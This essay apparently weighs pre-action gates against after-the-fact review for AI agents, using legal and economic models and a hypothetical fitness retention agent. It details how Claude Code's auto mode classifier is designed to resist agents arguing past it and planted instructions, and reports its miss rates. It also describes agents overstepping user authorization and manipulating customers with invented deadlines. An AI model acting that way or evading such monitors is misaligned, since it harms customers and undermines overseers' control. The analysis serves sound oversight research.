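The First Amendment limits governments, not fitness companies, so only the reasons behind the doctrine could apply here. Several of those reasons are weaker when a gate restrains software. Nobody owes the retention agent a hearing before refusing its draft. A refusal does not deter the agent from future work, and the agent can write another draft in seconds. The company loses some sales, but it chose to install the gate.

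The reasons are stronger when applied to the people the agent serves. Suppose a customer asks it to send her fitness records to her new physiotherapist, and the gate blocks the request because health data would leave the company. She is then in much the same position as the exhibitor, except that he knew the board was blocking him, while she may know only that the records never arrived. If the gate blocks a message about a discount that really does end tonight, she will not know there was anything to complain about.

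This ignorance can bias a gate even if no one running it is inclined to censor. Its engineers will hear about missed violations from angry customers and regulators but will hear about few false blocks, so they have a reason to keep making the gate stricter.

Delay is less of a problem when software decides than when the gate holds an action for a person to review. If a cancellation request waits over a weekend and the renewal date passes on Sunday, the company charges the customer for another year. A time limit on holds would help, as would a reviewer who does not work for the team that runs the gate. But copying *Freedman*'s burden of proof everywhere would be reckless. The Court put that burden on the censor because it valued speech highly, and a company's wish to send a customer's diagnosis to a marketing firm has no comparable value.

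### A hearing before or after the loss

An agent can also take things away from customers, for example by closing their accounts. A customer may want someone to stop the agent until she has had a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar question about government benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability payments since 1968. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his condition, which led to a dispute over whether the government had to give him an evidentiary hearing before it ended the payments.

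The trial court thought the hearing had to come before disability benefits ended because, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, disability decisions may involve subjective judgements about conflicting evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the hearing could come later. It weighed three factors: how much the decision affects the person; how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk; and the government's interests, including the burden of the extra procedure.

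The trial court used the need for judgement to support an earlier hearing, whereas supporters of judging afterwards use it to support a later one. Open texture alone cannot settle the timing, which also depends on whether a later decision can remedy any harm. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* notes that a person who won at the later hearing received full retroactive payments.

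A rough calculation shows how the three factors might apply at the retention company. Suppose the agent closes 200 accounts a day for suspected abuse, and 10 of the closures are mistakes. Holding a hearing before every closure would cost $15 per hearing and prevent eight of those mistakes a day. The company would pay $3,000 a day, or $375 for each mistake prevented. If it can reopen an account and add a free month, a hearing after the closure is probably good enough. If the agent were about to disclose a diagnosis, $375 would seem a low price for preventing a mistake.

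### From a record to a remedy

Judging an agent's act afterwards is useful only if somebody can establish what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports the email for improperly disclosing information. The paper argues that a defensible verdict on the email needs five things, which the table applies to the message about regaining fitness.

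| What the auditor needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The action, in enough detail to reconstruct it | The log shows that the agent sent a message, but not the text. |
| The context in which it happened | Nobody can tell that the gate had refused two earlier drafts. |
| Enough information to apply the policy | The log omits the discount's real end date, so nobody can check the deadline. |
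| The chain of responsibility | The log names the mail tool, but not the agent that chose the words. |
| Protection against tampering | The company could have edited the log after the complaint. |

The refused drafts matter because they help an auditor tell whether the final message is an honest correction or an attempt to get around the gate. The end date matters because, as Nian and colleagues prove, if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries record, no auditor can decide from the log whether the agent complied, even if the log records many more messages without that field.

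The company can protect the log by putting in each entry a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that if an entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. A digital signature lets an outsider check the entries without trusting the company. Neither method can show whether an entry was accurate when it was written.

Nian and colleagues also claim that enforcement during execution produces much of the evidence for later audits. They rely on tests of Aegis, a gate some of them built. Aegis writes a signed record of each tool call and its decision about that call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

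At that speed, Aegis would delay the retention agent by about a minute and a half in total over a day of 10,000 actions. At the same error rate, it would also wrongly stop about 120 of those actions. The short delay is good evidence that a checkpoint can keep detailed records without slowing an agent much. It is weaker evidence that auditing requires blocking, because a company that prefers to judge afterwards could install a checkpoint that lets everything through and writes almost the same records.

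These tests cover only parts of an audit. Nian and colleagues used their own tools throughout and did not follow a violation in any deployed system through to a verdict. Aegis records which component carried out an action more reliably than who started the chain of requests behind it. Nian and colleagues also discuss a method for working out from the final text which agent wrote which part when the logs are missing. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 21–24% in a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, which is far too inaccurate to assign blame.

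Once the component is identified, a person or company still has to answer for it, since a mail tool cannot refund a customer. The deployer should name that party before the agent starts work. The customer then needs a way to complain that does not go through the retention agent, which would have an incentive to talk her out of complaining. Audits can find some violations that nobody reports.

Somebody must then rule on the case. Nian and colleagues deal only with policies that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a requirement for prior approval. They leave open how to check a ban on disclosing information that "could identify the customer", and a ban on manipulation is even harder to check. The log can supply the facts about a message, but people have to decide whether it broke the rule. They should give reasons so that the customer can challenge the ruling, the engineers know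 what to change, and the next panel can treat similar messages alike. By Kaplow's reasoning about precedent, the company should also publish the ruling at once, because others can't use it as guidance until then.

The remedy should reach beyond the person who complained. If the log shows that 300 other customers received the same false deadline, the company can offer them all refunds. To do so, it has to keep detailed customer records, possibly including the surgery note it was supposed to protect. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with privacy law but do not resolve it.

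### Hindsight

An obvious objection to judging afterwards is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. A panel that has just heard from a frightened customer may think anyone could have foreseen that the message would frighten her. It might then penalize the company for bad luck as though the company had been careless.

One remedy is to split the review between two people. The first sees only the information that existed when the agent sent the message, and decides whether it was acceptable to send. The second learns what happened afterward and sets the compensation. This is easier with an agent than with a human employee, because a good log records what information the agent had, while an employee's memory of what she knew may have changed. The company can also mix in messages that nobody complained about, so that the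 first reviewer can't guess the outcome just from being asked to review a message.

But reviewers should still give outcomes some weight, since seeing them was a large part of the reason for waiting. Treating an outcome as evidence of how risky an act was can be sound inference rather than bias. Suppose a panel thinks it equally likely that a message misleads 1% or 20% of its readers. If the panel picks one reader at random and finds that the message misled her, the probability that the rate is 20% rises from 50% to 20/21, or about 95%.

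Complaints do not come from randomly chosen readers, however. If the agent sent the message to 1,000 people, it almost certainly misled someone even at the 1% rate, so the panel learns almost nothing from one complaint. The panel has to find out how many people received the message and how many of them it misled. It can get the first number from the log, and the company can estimate the second by surveying a random sample of recipients.

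Hindsight can also affect a gate, because people choose its threshold, and they may well do so the week after something has gone wrong.

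## The case for using both, and how to compare them

Governments often block in advance and also impose liability afterwards. An American drug maker has to test a drug before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and patients can still sue if the drug injures them. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives this example and another of a cement plant near a hospital, which faces both zoning rules and nuisance suits. The fitness company could also put a gate in front of its retention agent and run a complaints panel. Whether it should use both depends on how much each adds to the other.

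### Four things that decide between regulation and liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares safety rules that apply before an accident with liability for the harm afterwards. He names four considerations:

- whether a public authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the private party could pay for all the harm it might do
- how likely it is that anyone would sue
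- how much each method costs to administer.

**Knowledge.** Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the example of someone who chops down a backyard tree that hits a neighbor's garage. No authority would know much about that particular tree, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the owner and make him pay for any damage. Engineers who build a manipulation gate similarly know little about the particular cases it will judge, whereas those who build a health-data gate already know what to forbid.

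The argument for leaving decisions to the better-informed party assumes that this party also wants to avoid paying. The tree's owner does. The retention agent has the customer's details, but the company pays the compensation, so the company has to turn each ruling into a change in how the agent behaves.

Liability deters less when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company with $3 million in assets has an agent that leaks the health data of 50,000 customers, each of whom is owed $1,000. The company would owe $50 million but could lose only $3 million, so it would have no more reason to prevent the leak than to prevent a $3 million accident. The threat of liability is therefore much weaker for a mass disclosure than for a steady trickle of manipulative messages, because the company can easily pay $200 for each wrongful renewal.

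**Likelihood of suit.** Shavell notes that victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread thinly over many people. A customer who starts seeing advertisements for knee braces can't easily tell which company disclosed her operation. A customer who notices she was manipulated is unlikely to hire a lawyer over $200. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that liability may undercompensate groups whose individual losses are too small to litigate but large in total. A free complaints panel and random audits would reduce this problem.

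**Administrative cost.** A court examines a person's conduct only if harm has occurred, whereas an inspector examines it whether or not harm occurs. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that this gives negligence law a built-in cost advantage over regulation, and that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. Software weakens this advantage because a gate, once built, may be able to check 10,000 actions for a few dollars. Blocking permitted messages by mistake could cost the company far more than the checks.

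For health data, the first three considerations favor a gate. For manipulation, they conflict. The company knows too little in advance to write a good test, but too few customers will complain afterwards.

### Shavell's model of joint use

In Shavell's model, each party spends an amount x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident. An accident causes harm h. Some parties would cause more harm than others, and each party knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h is distributed. The ideal level of care minimizes the total cost

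x + p(x)·h.

Under liability, a party instead minimizes

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y),

where q is the chance that the victim sues and y is the value of the party's assets. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the party takes too little care. But more dangerous parties still take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

A regulator who can't observe h has to set one standard for everybody. The best one is the level of care that suits a party of average dangerousness. It makes safer parties spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

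With both methods in force, each party takes the required level of care or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The regulator can then relax the standard, because liability will still push the more dangerous parties above it.

Shavell gives an example in which parties' potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If regulation is the only method, the best standard requires parties to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows the results when liability is also available.

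| Assets and chance of suit | Better method if used alone | Best standard under joint use | Parties for whom the standard matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with potential harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with potential harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

Shavell finds that joint use is generally an advantage, with exceptions at both extremes. It is best in the first two rows. In the last row, it is no better than regulation alone, because liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard. At the other extreme, if victims always sue and injurers can always pay, liability alone produces the ideal level of care.

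He also considers a danger that only the regulator knows about. If parties underestimate it, the standard should be higher. If they overestimate it enough, there should be no standard, because liability already makes them too careful. The fitness company might underestimate the danger if the agent's developer knows that the agent tends to invent deadlines and the company doesn't.

Shavell's $70 standard costs nothing to a party that already spends $80, but a gate that mistakes honest messages for manipulative ones can block even the most careful sender. Shavell says that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change his analysis, but he is considering parties who get away with ignoring the standard, not parties the regulator stops by mistake. His result therefore doesn't guarantee that a company should add a gate to its reviews.

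### When nobody knows what the court will demand

Shavell's argument depends on injurers who escape suit or can't pay. Kolstad and colleagues find a reason for joint use that applies even when every victim sues and every injurer can pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for the whole harm if its precautions fall short of what the court requires, and nothing otherwise. The firm must choose its precautions before it knows what the court will require.

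Suppose the fitness company should ideally spend $10,000 on testing its agent, which leaves $6,000 of expected harm. If the company thinks a court will require between $9,000 and $11,000, with every amount equally likely, then spending $10,000 gives it a 50% chance of being held liable. Spending another $1,000 removes that risk and saves $3,000 in expected compensation, so the company will spend too much.

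Now suppose the court might require the company to have spent anything from nothing to $20,000. Spending another $1,000 reduces the chance of liability by only five percentage points, which saves the company about $300. It also prevents up to $1,000 of harm, but the company would have had to pay for only about half of that. The company saves at most about $800, so it won't spend the extra $1,000, and it will probably spend less than the ideal $10,000.

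Kolstad and colleagues find that a little uncertainty generally makes firms too careful and a lot makes them too careless. In their model, a minimum safety rule always increases precautions, so it helps when firms are too careless and makes matters worse when they are already too careful. Where a minimum helps, it should usually be set below the ideal level of precaution, because the risk of liability pushes firms to exceed the minimum. They acknowledge that these results depend on how a firm revises its beliefs about the court when it learns of the minimum, and they assume the firm only rules out the possibility that the court will require less than that.

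A ban on manipulation is open-textured, so people can't be sure what a later judge will demand. That uncertainty is a good reason to add a minimum to the ban, but the open texture also makes the ban harder for a gate to apply. The company can largely avoid this problem by having the gate enforce only the clearest part of the ban and leaving the rest to the panel. For example, the gate could refuse any message that gives a deadline different from the discount's recorded end date.

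A minimum may become less necessary over time. After several years of published rulings, the company might know the panel's views so well that its agent avoids mentioning discounts at all. A stricter gate would then make an already overcautious agent even more cautious.

### Judges who make mistakes

A judge ruling after the fact can also punish a firm that did nothing wrong. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) studies how this risk keeps firms from doing useful things. In its model, firms are either safe or unsafe, and only the unsafe ones need to take precautions. The court can see whether a firm took precautions, but it sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed to.

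Suppose precautions cost $100,000. An unsafe firm that skips them has a 10% chance of an accident, after which the court identifies it as unsafe 80% of the time. Damages must be at least $100,000/(0.1 × 0.8), or $1.25 million, to make precautions worthwhile. A safe firm has a 2% chance of an accident, after which the court mistakes it for an unsafe one 20% of the time. Its expected liability is 0.02 × 0.2 × $1.25 million, or $5,000. If it expects to earn less than that, it will stay out of the market, even if its product would have been worth millions to the public.

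A regulator can help by identifying safe firms in advance and reducing the damages they might face. This can be worthwhile even if the regulator also makes mistakes, provided it is accurate enough. But it helps only when an activity's value to society differs from what the firm earns from it. When the two are equal, courts alone can achieve the ideal outcome by making every firm pay for all the harm it causes.

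Schwartzstein and Shleifer would exempt approved firms from liability entirely if the activity does more good than harm even when unsafe firms take no precautions. They think this might hold for vaccines. If careless activity does more harm than good, as with aircraft maintenance, they would reduce approved firms' damages rather than eliminate them.

On this reasoning, the gate's approval alone should not exempt the retention company from all penalties for a manipulative message. Even a reduced penalty is hard to justify, because the company probably gains more from a retention message than society does. Some of its gain comes from customers who would have been better off leaving. The case for a reduction is stronger when the agent sends a customer's fitness records to her new physiotherapist, because much of the benefit goes to the customer.

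Advance approval can also discourage precautions. In the model, unsafe firms that the regulator mistakenly classifies as safe stop taking them. A retention team that faced no penalty for approved messages would have little reason to look for manipulation that the gate missed.

This kind of regulator judges a firm or a design, not each act. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a test before deployment. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) argue in *Regulating Algorithms* that human decision-makers can rarely be tested this way. A bank can't fully describe in advance how a loan officer will use her discretion, but it can run a lending algorithm on thousands of applications before using it. Gillis and colleagues also argue that rules set before training are too rigid, and that penalties based on outcomes can punish a lender for a bad economy. A rule about the trained algorithm avoids both problems,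 although checking compliance may be expensive. The regulator can also check after something has gone wrong.

The fitness company could test each new version of its agent on 1,000 old cancellation requests and reject any version that manipulated customers too often. This test would be less informative than testing a lending algorithm, because the agent writes free text and customers can reply in ways the old requests don't cover. The company would still need a way to handle individual messages.

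### A simple comparison of losses

None of these models includes a gate that refuses individual permitted actions by mistake, but a simple calculation can. It uses seven quantities:

- v is the share of actions that violate the constraint.
- m is the gate's miss rate.
- f is its false-block rate, the share of permitted actions that it refuses.
- H is the harm of a violation.
- B is the value of a permitted action.
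- d is the detection probability, the chance that a review finds a given violation.
- r is the share of the harm that the company repairs once it finds a violation.

Leaving out running costs and deterrence for now, the average loss per action is

Gate loss = v·m·H + (1 − v)·f·B

Review loss = v·H·(1 − d·r).

The gate causes losses through misses and false blocks. Reviews don't block anything, so the only loss is the harm that nobody repairs. If the company uses both, reviewers can repair some of the harm from the violations that the gate misses:

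Joint loss = v·m·H·(1 − d·r) + (1 − v)·f·B.

Suppose 0.2% of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are violations, or 20 a day. Each violation does $1,000 of harm, and each permitted action is worth $5. Reviewers find 30% of violations, and the company then repairs 80% of the harm from those. For a clear rule, the gate misses 20% of violations and blocks 2% of permitted actions. For an open-textured constraint, it misses 60% and blocks 15%. These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on how accurate the gate is, how many violations reviewers find and how much harm the company can undo.

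| Daily loss | Clear rule | Open-textured constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gate only | $4,998 | $19,485 |
| Review only | $15,200 | $15,200 |
| Both | $4,038 | $16,605 |

For the clear rule, the gate is far better than reviews, and using both is better still. For the open-textured constraint, the gate is barely better than doing nothing, because it prevents $8,000 of harm a day but blocks permitted actions worth $7,485. Reviews alone cost less than the gate or the combination, so using both is not always best.

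If the company can't repair any of the harm, reviews cost $20,000 a day and the gate costs slightly less, at $19,485. The same inaccurate gate can therefore be worth having for irreparable violations but not for reparable ones.

### When adding a gate pays

Adding a gate to existing reviews pays when the joint loss is smaller than the review loss, which happens when

(1 − v)·f·B < v·(1 − m)·H·(1 − d·r).

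The left side is the value of the permitted actions that the gate blocks. The right side is the harm from the violations it stops, minus the part that reviews would have repaired. In the open-textured example, the gate stops eight violations a day and blocks 1,497 permitted actions, or about 187 for each violation stopped. Those 187 actions are worth $936, while stopping the violation saves $760, because reviews would have recovered an average of $240 of the $1,000 in harm.

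The result is sensitive to the numbers. The gate would be worth using if a violation did more than about $1,230 of harm, or if a permitted action were worth less than about $4.06. A narrower gate could also be worth using. If it blocked only the most blatant messages, so that it missed 80% of violations but blocked just 2% of permitted actions, the joint loss would fall to $13,158, the lowest of any option for the open-textured constraint. Even a gate that misses most violations can complement reviews well if it rarely blocks permitted actions.

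This resembles Shavell's finding that regulators should relax the standard when liability is also in force. Suppose the gate can estimate the probability that a message is a violation. If there are no reviews, the company should block the message when that probability exceeds

B/(B + H),

which is about 0.50% here. With reviews, the harm left to prevent is H·(1 − d·r), and the threshold rises to about 0.65%. If reviews repaired 90% of all harm, it would be about 4.8%.

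These calculations leave out several things, including the agent's ability to rewrite blocked messages. A false block costs less than $5 if the agent can quickly write an acceptable replacement. If it did so for half of the blocked messages, the joint loss with the original open-textured gate would be about $12,860, and adding the gate would save money. But an agent that keeps rewriting might find a manipulative version that gets through, which would raise the miss rate.

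The formula for joint use also assumes that reviewers are as likely to find the violations the gate missed as any others, but those violations may be subtler. If reviewers found only 10% of them, the original gate and reviews together would cost $18,525. If the reviewers used the same classifier as the gate, they might find none, and the cost would be $19,485, the same as with the gate alone. Joint use therefore works best when the two methods make different mistakes.

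The formulas leave out the cost of running reviews, so adding reviews to a gate always appears to help. In the original examples, adding reviews saves another $2,880 a day with the open-textured gate but only $960 with the clear-rule gate. A review panel that cost $1,000 a day would be worth adding to the open-textured gate but not quite to the clear-rule gate, although it might cost less if the gate left it fewer cases.

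Deterrence strengthens the case for reviews. If the prospect of penalties led the company to improve the agent and halve the number of violations, the loss under reviews alone would fall from $15,200 to $7,600. Adding the gate for the open-textured rule would then be even worse, since it would stop only four violations a day while blocking about as many permitted messages as before. For the clear rule, reviews alone would match the gate only if penalties prevented about two-thirds of violations.

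### Putting a price on what the constraint forbids

A supporter of absolute constraints will object that the company banned manipulation so that nobody could trade it against revenue, yet the calculation trades one manipulated customer against 200 permitted messages. The calculation also adds together losses that fall on different people. Customers bear most of the harm from misses, while the company bears much of the cost of false blocks, so the company could use the total to justify harming customers by pointing to its own savings.

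The usual reply is that a fallible enforcer has to choose between kinds of error whether or not it puts a number on how bad each one is. The company already makes that choice when it sets the gate's threshold. The legal scholar Thomas Lambert makes this kind of comparison for large digital platforms. He accepts that antitrust enforcement after the fact is slow and indeterminate, but concludes that these drawbacks probably do less harm than the errors that advance rules of conduct would produce.

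This reply justifies comparing errors, but not every way of adding them up. The company could respect the objection by first limiting the number of manipulated customers and only then minimizing its other losses. In the open-textured example, 20 customers a day receive a manipulative message under reviews alone, 16 when the narrow gate is added and 12 when the original gate is added instead. If the company allowed at most 15, it would have to use the original gate with reviews, at a loss of $16,605 a day. The limit would therefore cost it $3,447 a day compared with using the narrow gate and reviews.

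## Whether a gate can judge an open-textured constraint on the spot

The case for putting a gate in front of the fitness company's retention agent depends heavily on how many manipulative messages the gate would miss and how many honest ones it would block. Some legal scholars expect software to become so good at this kind of judgement that lawmakers will no longer need vague standards. The measurements so far are mixed. One commercial gate missed 17% of violations in its maker's test and 81% in an independent one.

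### From a standard to a command

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that artificial intelligence would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would work out a simple command, called a micro-directive, for each possible situation. In their traffic example, the goal might be to keep road deaths below a certain number, and each driver would get a speed limit that changes with the weather and the time of day. The limit would be as clear as a rule but would fit the driver's circumstances as closely as a standard.

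The equivalent for the retention agent is a gate that turns "do not manipulate" into "do not send this sentence to this customer".

Traffic suits this scheme because road deaths are easy to count. Software can learn which facts affect a goal, but somebody must first state the goal in measurable terms. The company might choose "few customers cancel within a week of renewing". The software could meet that goal by permitting only honest messages, or by permitting messages that leave customers too embarrassed to cancel.

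Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. It argues that better legal search and prediction reduce uncertainty about how a court will apply a standard, so lawmakers can rely more on standards and case-by-case law, which adapt to new situations. At the company, the complaints panel would keep deciding what counts as manipulation, and the gate would predict how the panel would rule on each draft. This seems to describe more accurately what a gate can do with an open-textured constraint. The gate's command is then a forecast of the panel's ruling, and the company can measure how often it is wrong.

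Machines can also mistranslate a constraint into commands without anyone noticing. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to turn four English legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm, and two of those put the obligation on the wrong people. Four statements and a model from 2023 are weak evidence about current systems, but the test does show that a company can't tell whether its gate applies the right constraint just by checking that the code runs.

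### What the EU's ban on manipulation asks a judge to know

The EU's AI Act has its own ban on manipulation, and much of it concerns things nobody knows when an agent acts. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), so the ban could well apply to a retention agent.

Article 5(1)(a) has several elements, and a violation requires all of them. The table shows how they apply to the message telling the convalescent customer that most members never regain their fitness and that her discount ends tonight.

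| Element | What a gate could check before sending | What emerges later, if at all |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The discount's real end date, and whether any figures support the claim about other members | Very little |
| Their objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | The company's instructions to the agent | How she understood the message |
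| The person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | How similar customers responded to similar messages | Whether she renews, and what she says she would have done |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | The price, and the fact that she is recovering from surgery | Her actual losses and distress |

The gate can largely settle the first element from records, but it has to predict most of the rest. The Act allows for some prediction, since harm only has to be "reasonably likely" and a distorting objective is enough even without a distorting effect.

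Waiting helps less than one might expect in judging whether the message changed the customer's decision, because nobody observes what she would have done without it. Suppose the company had sent a false deadline to 1,000 customers, of whom 300 renewed, and an honest message to 1,000 similar customers, of whom 200 renewed. The false deadline probably caused about 100 of the 300 renewals, assuming that it put nobody off, but the company can't tell which 100. A gate with access to this result would know nearly as much about the next customer's decision as a panel that knew only that she had renewed, but the panel has the advantage of being able to ask her.

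The Act's ban is also narrower than the company's. One unwanted $200 renewal may not amount to significant harm, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. The company wants to prevent manipulation even when the loss is small, so its gate doesn't have to assess whether the harm is significant, but it still has to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

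### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Whether a user authorized an action is another open-textured question. A user who says "delete this file" has clearly authorized the agent to delete it, but one who says "tidy this up" may or may not have. Anthropic, an AI company, uses a gate to judge this question in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer.

Claude Code used to ask the user by default to approve each command and file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to them. Some users turned the requests off altogether. Auto mode is meant as a middle course, with software doing the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions:

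- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that fall under narrow permissions the user has already set.
- Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because she can review them with version control, software that records each change.
- Everything else, including commands to the operating system and requests to outside services, goes to a classifier.

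The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, it processes the same material again, reasoning step by step, and can reverse the block.

The gate applies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders, with a short list of exceptions. It also takes into account what the user asked for, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

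The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue its way past the classifier, and removed the results because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Restoring this material in a test made the classifier worse at catching unauthorized actions. But without it, the classifier may lack a fact it needs. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

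The retention company would face a similar choice. The agent's notes might show that it chose a message because of the customer's surgery, but they might also contain a persuasive excuse for doing so.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than a lost task.

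### The maker's figures

Anthropic published error rates for the gate in March 2026. They come from 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that overstepped the agent's authority, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Permitted actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

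The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks, but it also let through about 11% of the real oversteps that the first stage had caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, or treated approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

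So the gate did worst where the constraint was open-textured. A classifier can learn from examples that overwriting history is dangerous, but what "clean up" covers depends on what the person who said it meant. A gate could have the same trouble enforcing the ban on disclosing health data. Suppose a customer agrees that the company may "share my data with partners who can help me train", and the agent tries to send the note about her surgery to a marketing firm. The gate could easily recognize the note as health data and still treat her agreement as permission to send it.

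The 17% figure is also imprecise, since it is based on about nine misses in 52 and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged later. It therefore omits oversteps that nobody noticed, which are probably harder for a classifier to detect too.

### How people do at the same task

Without a classifier, a tired person often has to judge each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary approval request. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after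 50 or more requests.

Testers also added little to the gate. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so a tester working behind the gate would have caught about 5% of its misses, compared with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers caught overall.

This is good evidence that people who approve actions one at a time stop reading them. The size of the gap is less certain, because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose than a normal user, and because Anthropic was testing its own product. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, so it measured attention more than the ability to interpret an ambiguous request, which the retention company would need from a reviewer.

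Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People seem to judge better when an agent asks them to approve something larger than a single action. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents. The retention company could ask a manager to approve each new kind of offer rather than each message.

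Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### The independent test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named a single target, and others referred vaguely to a range of targets. For each request, they fixed in advance which targets the user had authorized, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. They then added similar but unauthorized targets, such as a colleague's branch with nearly the same name.

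The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 22 (19.8%) of the 111 authorized actions. Some of the violations it missed were actions the gate does not inspect. The classifier judged 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the violations among them and blocking 31.9% of the authorized actions.

These rates differ so much from Anthropic's mainly because the two samples contain different kinds of cases. Most of what Anthropic's employees do with the agent is presumably routine, so most of the 10,000 decisions were easy. Ji and colleagues tested only hard cases, and they chose ones that depend on facts the classifier often doesn't have. Some depend on whether a job belongs to the user or a colleague, which the agent usually learns from the results of earlier commands. The classifier never receives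 those results. Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict the 17%.

In both tests, the gate seemed to have trouble judging whether the user had allowed an action. When the targets were in a high-impact environment, such as a live service, the share of permitted actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the share of violations it missed fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. It also missed 94.4% of violations when the request named a single target, compared with 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, though differences between the tasks explain part of this. The classifier apparently reacts more to how dangerous an action looks than to whether the user allowed it, which fits Anthropic's finding that most misses came from misjudging consent.

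Ji and colleagues tested one agent model in simulated environments and ran each request once. Another Claude model decided which actions were violations, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. The results apply to auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects. In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, such changes cut the miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were malicious, so the result doesn't show whether the gate got better at interpreting ambiguous requests from honest users.

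### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

The table applies each set of error rates to the earlier example of 20 violations a day, in which the loss without any enforcement was $20,000.

| Source of the error rates | Violations caught | Permitted actions blocked | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, both stages | about 17 | 40 | $3,600 |
| Anthropic, first stage alone | about 19 | 848 | $5,560 |
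| Ji and colleagues | about 4 | 1,976 | $26,080 |

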